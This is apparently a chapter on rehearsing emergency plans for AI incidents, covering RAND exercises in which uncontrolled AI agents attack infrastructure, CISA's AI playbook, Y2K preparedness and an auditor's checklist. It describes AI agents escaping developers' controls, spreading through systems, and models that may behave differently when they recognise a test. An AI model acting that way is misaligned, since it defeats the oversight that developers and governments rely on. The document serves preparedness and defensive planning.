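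## Rehearsing the plan and judging it afterwards

Officials can cheaply find gaps in a plan that looks complete on paper by rehearsing it in a tabletop exercise. They might discover, for example, that nobody knows who would sign a 72-hour emergency order on a Saturday night.

### How to build an exercise

The designers of an exercise begin with an objective that the players could fail to meet, such as getting two cloud accounts suspended within four hours. By the end, everyone will know whether the lead agency can do it. An objective like "raise awareness of AI risks" is less useful because almost any meeting can achieve it.

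Where possible, players act in their real jobs. Other people play the developer, the cloud company and the press, and a small control team releases pieces of news, called injects, at set times. A good inject forces the players to make a decision before the next one arrives. Observers record who decided, on what authority and how long it took.

The example below is made up. An AI agent may have rented servers outside its developer's company.

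| Time | News | Decision it forces | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pm | The developer rings to report the rental | Whom to call next | Whether the number worked, and minutes lost |
| 7.40 pm | The developer's head of testing blames an employee | Continue or stand down | Who settled the disagreement |
| 8.30 pm | The cloud company wants a legal order | Which power to use, and who signs | Whether anyone had a draft order |
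| 9.30 pm | A reporter has the story | Who speaks, and what to admit | Whether departments gave the same answer |
| 11 pm | The employee confirms the booking | How to end the response | Who told the cloud company |

The alarm in the exercise is deliberately false because officials who rehearse only disasters never practise standing down, and may come to expect every alarm to be real.

After the exercise, the organisers write a report that gives each gap one owner, a deadline and a test. For example, the head of operations might have to obtain night-time phone numbers for five cloud companies by 31 January, and a duty officer might ring all five in February to test them. This is much easier to check than "improve liaison with cloud companies", which a department could leave on its list for years.

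Many exercises fail because governments don't act on the lessons. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government and health bodies rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 recommendations. According to evidence at Britain's Covid inquiry, officials had completed only eight of them by June 2020, after the country's first lockdown.

### What a rehearsal can show

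Exercises are a good way to expose confusion over authority. In April 2024, more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations spent three days responding to fictional hackers who attacked cloud systems, mainly in food and agriculture. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) calls this a functional exercise, in which staff carry out their procedures from their own desks instead of describing them around a table. Participants rated the attack on the national severity scale and simulated setting up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. CISA concluded that the federal arrangements for coordinating a significant incident were not well understood, even though they were eight years old.

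An exercise can't show how likely an event is, because its designers have already decided that the event will happen. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal of its AI exercises is to prepare for events rather than predict them.

An exercise is weak evidence of how real leaders would behave. A player who shuts down a fictional power grid doesn't have to face people left without electricity. Even a former cabinet secretary has no election to worry about and knows the exercise will end that afternoon. If players can't find the right legal power in a calm room, real officials probably won't find it in a crisis, but good decisions by players don't mean that real officials would also decide well.

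### RAND's robot insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describes the most detailed public rehearsal of a loss of control. They ran the same scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour run simulated a meeting of the cabinet-level Principals Committee and required no preparation.

A facilitator played the national security adviser. The players represented the interests of their assigned departments but did not have to imitate the real officeholders. They had to assume that technology and world politics were much as they were at the time, except where the scenario changed them.

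In the first half, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupting services across the United States. There were reports of similar attacks around the world. An expert briefed the players and answered questions, but nobody told them who was responsible. They had to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

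The second half is set a week later, after investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

The players' first problem was that the best response to one culprit could be disastrous if another was responsible. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agent could spread, but the United States could hardly ask for that help while mobilising against China.

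They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. They leaned towards more aggressive action, even when it would be disruptive, because they feared a second attack.

| What players wanted | Runs that raised it | What was missing |
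|---|---|---|
| Quick analysis of the agents and of who was behind them | All four | Access to private networks' records; much of the expertise is in companies |
| A way to shut down selected machines | All four | A list of which machines exist and are at risk; arrangements with their makers, some of them abroad |
| A way to attack the rogue agents | All four | Any method they trusted |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | All four | Systems to fall back on if the agents had ruined the existing ones |
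| A private channel to China about rogue AI | All four | Contacts who already knew each other |
| A plan for talking to the public | Two | Agreement on what the public should do |
| Communications the agents could not corrupt | One | A network separate from the ordinary ones |

The players' sharpest disagreement about the public was over whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought the scale of the threat might require something like wartime civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither of the two groups that discussed this reached agreement. Players also worried about security and civil rights if the government required shutdown switches in many products.

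In the second half, players' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They asked what side effects their emergency measures would have, but had no estimates. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to disconnect, but that list is far too broad to identify specific systems to shut down.

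### How much weight the findings bear

The makeup of the groups matters when reading these results.

| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places, and only the fourth run resembled a meeting of people who had worked in government. The organisers invited officials from defence, foreign affairs, the Treasury, commerce and intelligence, but listed neither Homeland Security, whose agency CISA would help to run a real response, nor staff of AI companies. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier RAND exercise in the same "Day After" format that included people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. Someone from an AI company could have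 told the players which of their requests to a company were possible.

The strongest finding, that everything depends on identifying the culprit, is partly a result of how the exercise was designed. The designers withheld the culprit's identity and asked the players whom to blame, so the players talked about it a lot. The finding has some independent support from July 2026, when it was unclear for four days who had attacked Hugging Face.

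A more serious limitation is that the scenario begins with 26 people dead. Players did not have to persuade a minister to take the threat seriously, or decide whether an odd log entry justified waking anyone. Investigators were already certain that AI agents were responsible when the players found out. The exercise therefore skips the period when evidence is thin and a response might still take few resources. A sequel could start three weeks earlier, with an alert like the one OpenAI's staff explained away on 27 June.

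Players' requests for a capability also do not show that it would work. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may start with some of the requested capabilities, such as rapid attribution. Comparing those runs with the original ones could show which capability changes the outcome. This would take many runs, because each has a dozen players and one forceful personality can change the result.

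### The same method with a virus

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used the format for a biological threat in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. They held ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create, causing a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

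The players' top priority this time was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and they had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

Players in both exercises wanted to know sooner what was happening, but they needed different information. Laboratories can identify a new virus from samples, and doctors can start treating patients, without knowing who made it. In the robot scenario, players felt they could hardly choose a response until they knew who the attacker was. A government that bought only the capability at the top of one exercise's list would be poorly prepared for the other crisis.

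RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven more games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to identify in time who was responsible. They also found that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. That gap was easy to miss in the robot exercise, where everyone played a member of the president's cabinet.

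### An exercise from 2024 and what became of it

The US government held its first AI exercise with companies on 13 June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours working through a cyber incident involving an AI system, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that part of the work was agreeing on vocabulary with companies new to the field. CISA held a second exercise later that year.

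CISA's exercises addressed an earlier stage of the problem. WaterISAC reports that CISA wanted to learn about more than conventional cybersecurity incidents. Participants worked through how agencies and companies would cooperate and share information. Two years later, the urgent question was how to respond when a developer's own agents were the attackers.

The exercises produced a playbook, which CISA had promised by the end of 2024 and published in January 2025. It explains how companies and government can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. CISA said it would update the playbook regularly.

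The unit behind it, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, soon lost most of the people who did its daily work. When a contract expired in July 2025, the number of contractors from one firm fell from more than 100 to ten, according to unnamed sources cited by Cybersecurity Dive. The unit had few federal employees and had relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and help manage relations with over 100 agencies. A Federal News Network headline the next spring, *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026), suggested that the trouble had spread.

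The legal protection for sharing cybersecurity information was also uncertain. In September 2026, Congress extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act only until early December, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

None of this invalidates the playbook's advice, but a company following it in late 2026 should have checked that the person it planned to call still worked there. The federal practices of October 2026 call for drills and independent auditors, according to the National Law Review, and NIST is considering more tabletop exercises. Officials could save time by starting with the contacts from the 2024 exercises and calling each one.

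### What the companies rehearse

AI developers also hold crisis exercises. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were working through what would follow a catastrophic AI incident. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes the main scenario as a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. The cause could be a swarm of agents escaping from a company's test or a person misusing a model on the market. Several industry insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months.

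OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the planning reportedly concerns how to brief Congress before angry lawmakers write new rules, according to Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*.

A company has good reason to rehearse for hostile politicians, but that will not help a duty officer deal with an escaped AI agent. A more useful exercise starts an hour after the escape and tests whether the company can find the agent, stop it and reach the owner of the system it entered. Some developers may run such exercises privately. It is unclear from the published accounts whether any government official takes part, and they contain no findings that an outsider could check.

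In a joint exercise, the company would learn what officials need to know on the first call, and officials would learn how long the company takes to answer.

### The year 2000 problem

These rehearsals prepare for a disaster that may never come. If it doesn't, people will ask whether the preparation was worth the money. The best-documented attempt to answer that question concerns the year 2000 computer problem, and people still disagree about the answer.

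For decades programmers had saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so 1965 became 65. When 2000 arrived, stored as 00, many computers would read it as 1900. A bank's program might calculate that a loan from 1998 had lasted minus 98 years. Some programs would stop, while others would keep running and produce wrong answers.

Officials knew the date of the threat and how it worked. Engineers could move a test computer's clock forward and watch what happened. But officials did not know how many systems contained the fault, or whether small failures would combine into large ones, for instance if power stations and telephone networks failed together.

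President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 and appointed John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, to chair it. The Council brought together more than 30 federal agencies but could not order private companies to repair their computers. Koskinen worked through the agencies and trade associations that already dealt with each industry, asking them how ready their members were and pressing the slow ones.

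In October 1998 Congress gave companies limited legal protection for sharing information about their Year 2000 readiness, which encouraged them to tell others which products had failed tests and how to fix them. Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, gave departments letter grades for their progress. Voters could easily understand the grades, and a bad one embarrassed the department.

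The electricity industry held national year 2000 drills in April and September 1999. In June, a similar exercise at a Los Angeles sewage plant went wrong, and millions of gallons of raw sewage flowed into a park. The accident revealed a faulty procedure while engineers still had six months to correct it.

The Council's Information Coordination Center, which cost about $50 million, collected reports from agencies, states, industries and other countries over the New Year. New Zealand reached midnight 18 hours before Washington, so officials would have had most of a day's warning of power grid or telephone network failures. Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together in Colorado, in case a computer fault looked like an attack.

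The US government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems. The Commerce Department put the national total at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, and worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion. Organisations spent some of that money on new computers they would soon have needed anyway.

### A quiet New Year

Very little went wrong because of the Y2K bug. American intelligence agencies lost the ability to process pictures from some spy satellites for several hours. Monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering anyone. Slot machines stopped at racetracks in Delaware, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer more than $91,000 because its computer recorded a film as a century overdue.

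In one of the worst year 2000 failures, software at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so 154 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault until May 2000, by which time most people had stopped looking for such failures.

The Council's centre reopened for the leap day, 29 February, which some programs also handled wrongly. The Council then published its final report and closed that spring.

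### The countries that spent little

Critics soon pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late or spent much less than the United States and Britain, yet suffered no obvious catastrophe. The US State Department had been worried enough about Russia and three of its neighbours to let embassy families and non-essential staff leave before the New Year. Many small businesses had done nothing, and most of them were fine too.

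The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that such comparisons were strong evidence against the big repair programmes. If unprepared countries and firms did about as well as prepared ones, most organisations would have spent less by waiting and fixing whatever broke.

Koskinen's Council replied that many countries that spent little depended less on computers. It said those that started late could copy repairs others had already paid to develop, and that software companies sent the same corrected versions to customers everywhere. It added that some countries had been better prepared than outsiders believed, because reports about them were out of date.

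The first reply is more convincing for Russia than for Italy, a rich country with many computers. The second is stronger, but if late starters could safely use other people's repairs, some early spending in the United States could also have waited. But somebody had to find and fix the faults first, so not everyone could have waited.

The countries that did well are also an imperfect comparison group, because large banks across the rich world had repaired and tested their systems, even where governments moved slowly. The comparison therefore shows little about what would have happened if payment systems had gone unrepaired, though it shows much more about ordinary offices, where a wrong date on an invoice was a nuisance that someone could correct by hand.

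The decision rule for acting on weak evidence can roughly test whether the $100 billion spent on Y2K repairs was worthwhile. Assuming the repairs prevented 90% of the expected damage, that damage had to exceed about $111 billion, or 1.2% of American output in 1999, to justify the spending. A few weeks of disruption to banking and electricity could have cost that much. But even if the spending was worthwhile overall, parts of it could have been wasted. Repairing the payment systems may have been worth many times its cost, while checking every lift and office photocopier for faulty chips probably wasn't worth the money.

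Most plausibly, the danger was serious in large, old and closely connected systems and slight in most other places, so governments were right to act, but organisations often checked far too much. Nobody can prove how bad the damage would have been without repairs, because no major economy went without them.

### Telling prevention from a small threat

The argument over the year 2000 repairs is a large example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention can look unnecessary. Counting failures afterwards does not settle the argument. Suppose an agency repairs 1,000 systems and two fail. That could happen if 20% would have failed without repairs and the repairs were 99% effective, in which case they prevented 198 failures. It could also happen if only 1% would have failed and the repairs were 80% effective, in which case they prevented eight.

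The agency could distinguish between the explanations by leaving 50 similar but unimportant systems unrepaired. About ten would fail if the threat was large, and probably none or one if it was small. The comparison is useful only if the unrepaired systems resemble the repaired ones. The agency would learn little about a central bank's computer from a village library's, for example.

When no system can be left unprotected for comparison, investigators can test an old copy in a laboratory. They can also count how many of the faults engineers found beforehand would have stopped an important service rather than, for example, printed the wrong year. Finally, they can study the faults that people missed. If these did no more harm than putting the wrong date on a receipt, the threat was probably smaller than predicted, although engineers usually fix the most dangerous faults first.

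Forecasts help if people write them down in advance. In 1998, an official and a sceptic who disagreed about Y2K could each have written down how many payment failures they expected in the first week of 2000 in a country that had done little to prepare. Afterwards, both would have found it harder to claim that they had been right all along.

Developers can partly apply this to AI. After stopping an agent, they can give the same model the same task many times in a sealed copy of the environment, with the original controls in place. If the agent breaks out in 30 of 100 runs, there is good evidence that stopping it was justified. If it never does, the behaviour that led them to stop it may have been a one-off. This evidence would still be weaker than that from a year 2000 test, because a model may recognise the test and behave differently, whereas an accounting program cannot detect that an engineer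 has changed its clock.

A government's whole AI plan may have no comparison group. If no AI agent escapes in 2027, the plan may have worked, the developers may have improved their own controls, or the danger may have been small. A good plan can also fail against a severe threat, so whether a disaster happens is a bad measure of the plan. An auditor can learn more by checking whether the plan would work if someone used it today.

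### A checklist for an auditor

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Owner named | One job title and a deputy, in charge from the first call, both of whom know it | Two agencies each think the other leads |
| Trigger written | A fact that two strangers would judge the same way, with the action it starts | "Significant concern", with no action attached |
| Contacts tested | A log of calls answered at night and at weekends | A shared inbox that staff check once a day |
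| Powers checked | For each measure, the law, the person who can sign and a draft order | A reference to "existing authorities" |
| Last exercise dated | A date within the past year, the objective and the names of the players | Deputies and junior staff played every senior role |
| Fixes closed | An owner for each fix and proof that someone tested it again | Most entries still "in progress" |
| Ending rule | The condition for stopping, who decides, and a date when the measure lapses anyway | The measure continues until someone objects |

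The auditor should test a few of these directly. Calling the emergency number at 3 am on a Sunday takes five minutes and is more informative than a certificate that the number exists. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that on 30 November 2026 CISA urged organisations to exercise their response plans regularly and designate people with authority to contain an attack. An auditor could ask for those people's names and ask each one what they may switch off without permission.

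An average score would be misleading, because a single failure, such as a dead telephone line, can stop the response even if the other six answers are good. It would be better to report the first point at which the response would stop. The auditor should work outside the lead agency and have clearance to see its secrets. Horn's letter grades suggest that a public verdict can put pressure on departments, and the government can publish one without revealing sensitive details such as phone numbers.

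A pass should also expire early if something important changes. CISA's AI playbook might have passed most of these checks when the agency published it in January 2025, but six months later the auditor would have had to repeat them, starting with the contacts.

People who plan emergency measures often neglect to say when the measures should end. The 1976 swine flu programme had no agreed condition for stopping if the virus did not return. For measures against a suspected AI agent, the condition might be that searches by the developer and an outside team have found no running copy for 14 days. The measures should also lapse on a fixed date unless a named person renews them with new evidence, because investigators may never be able to prove that the last copy is gone.
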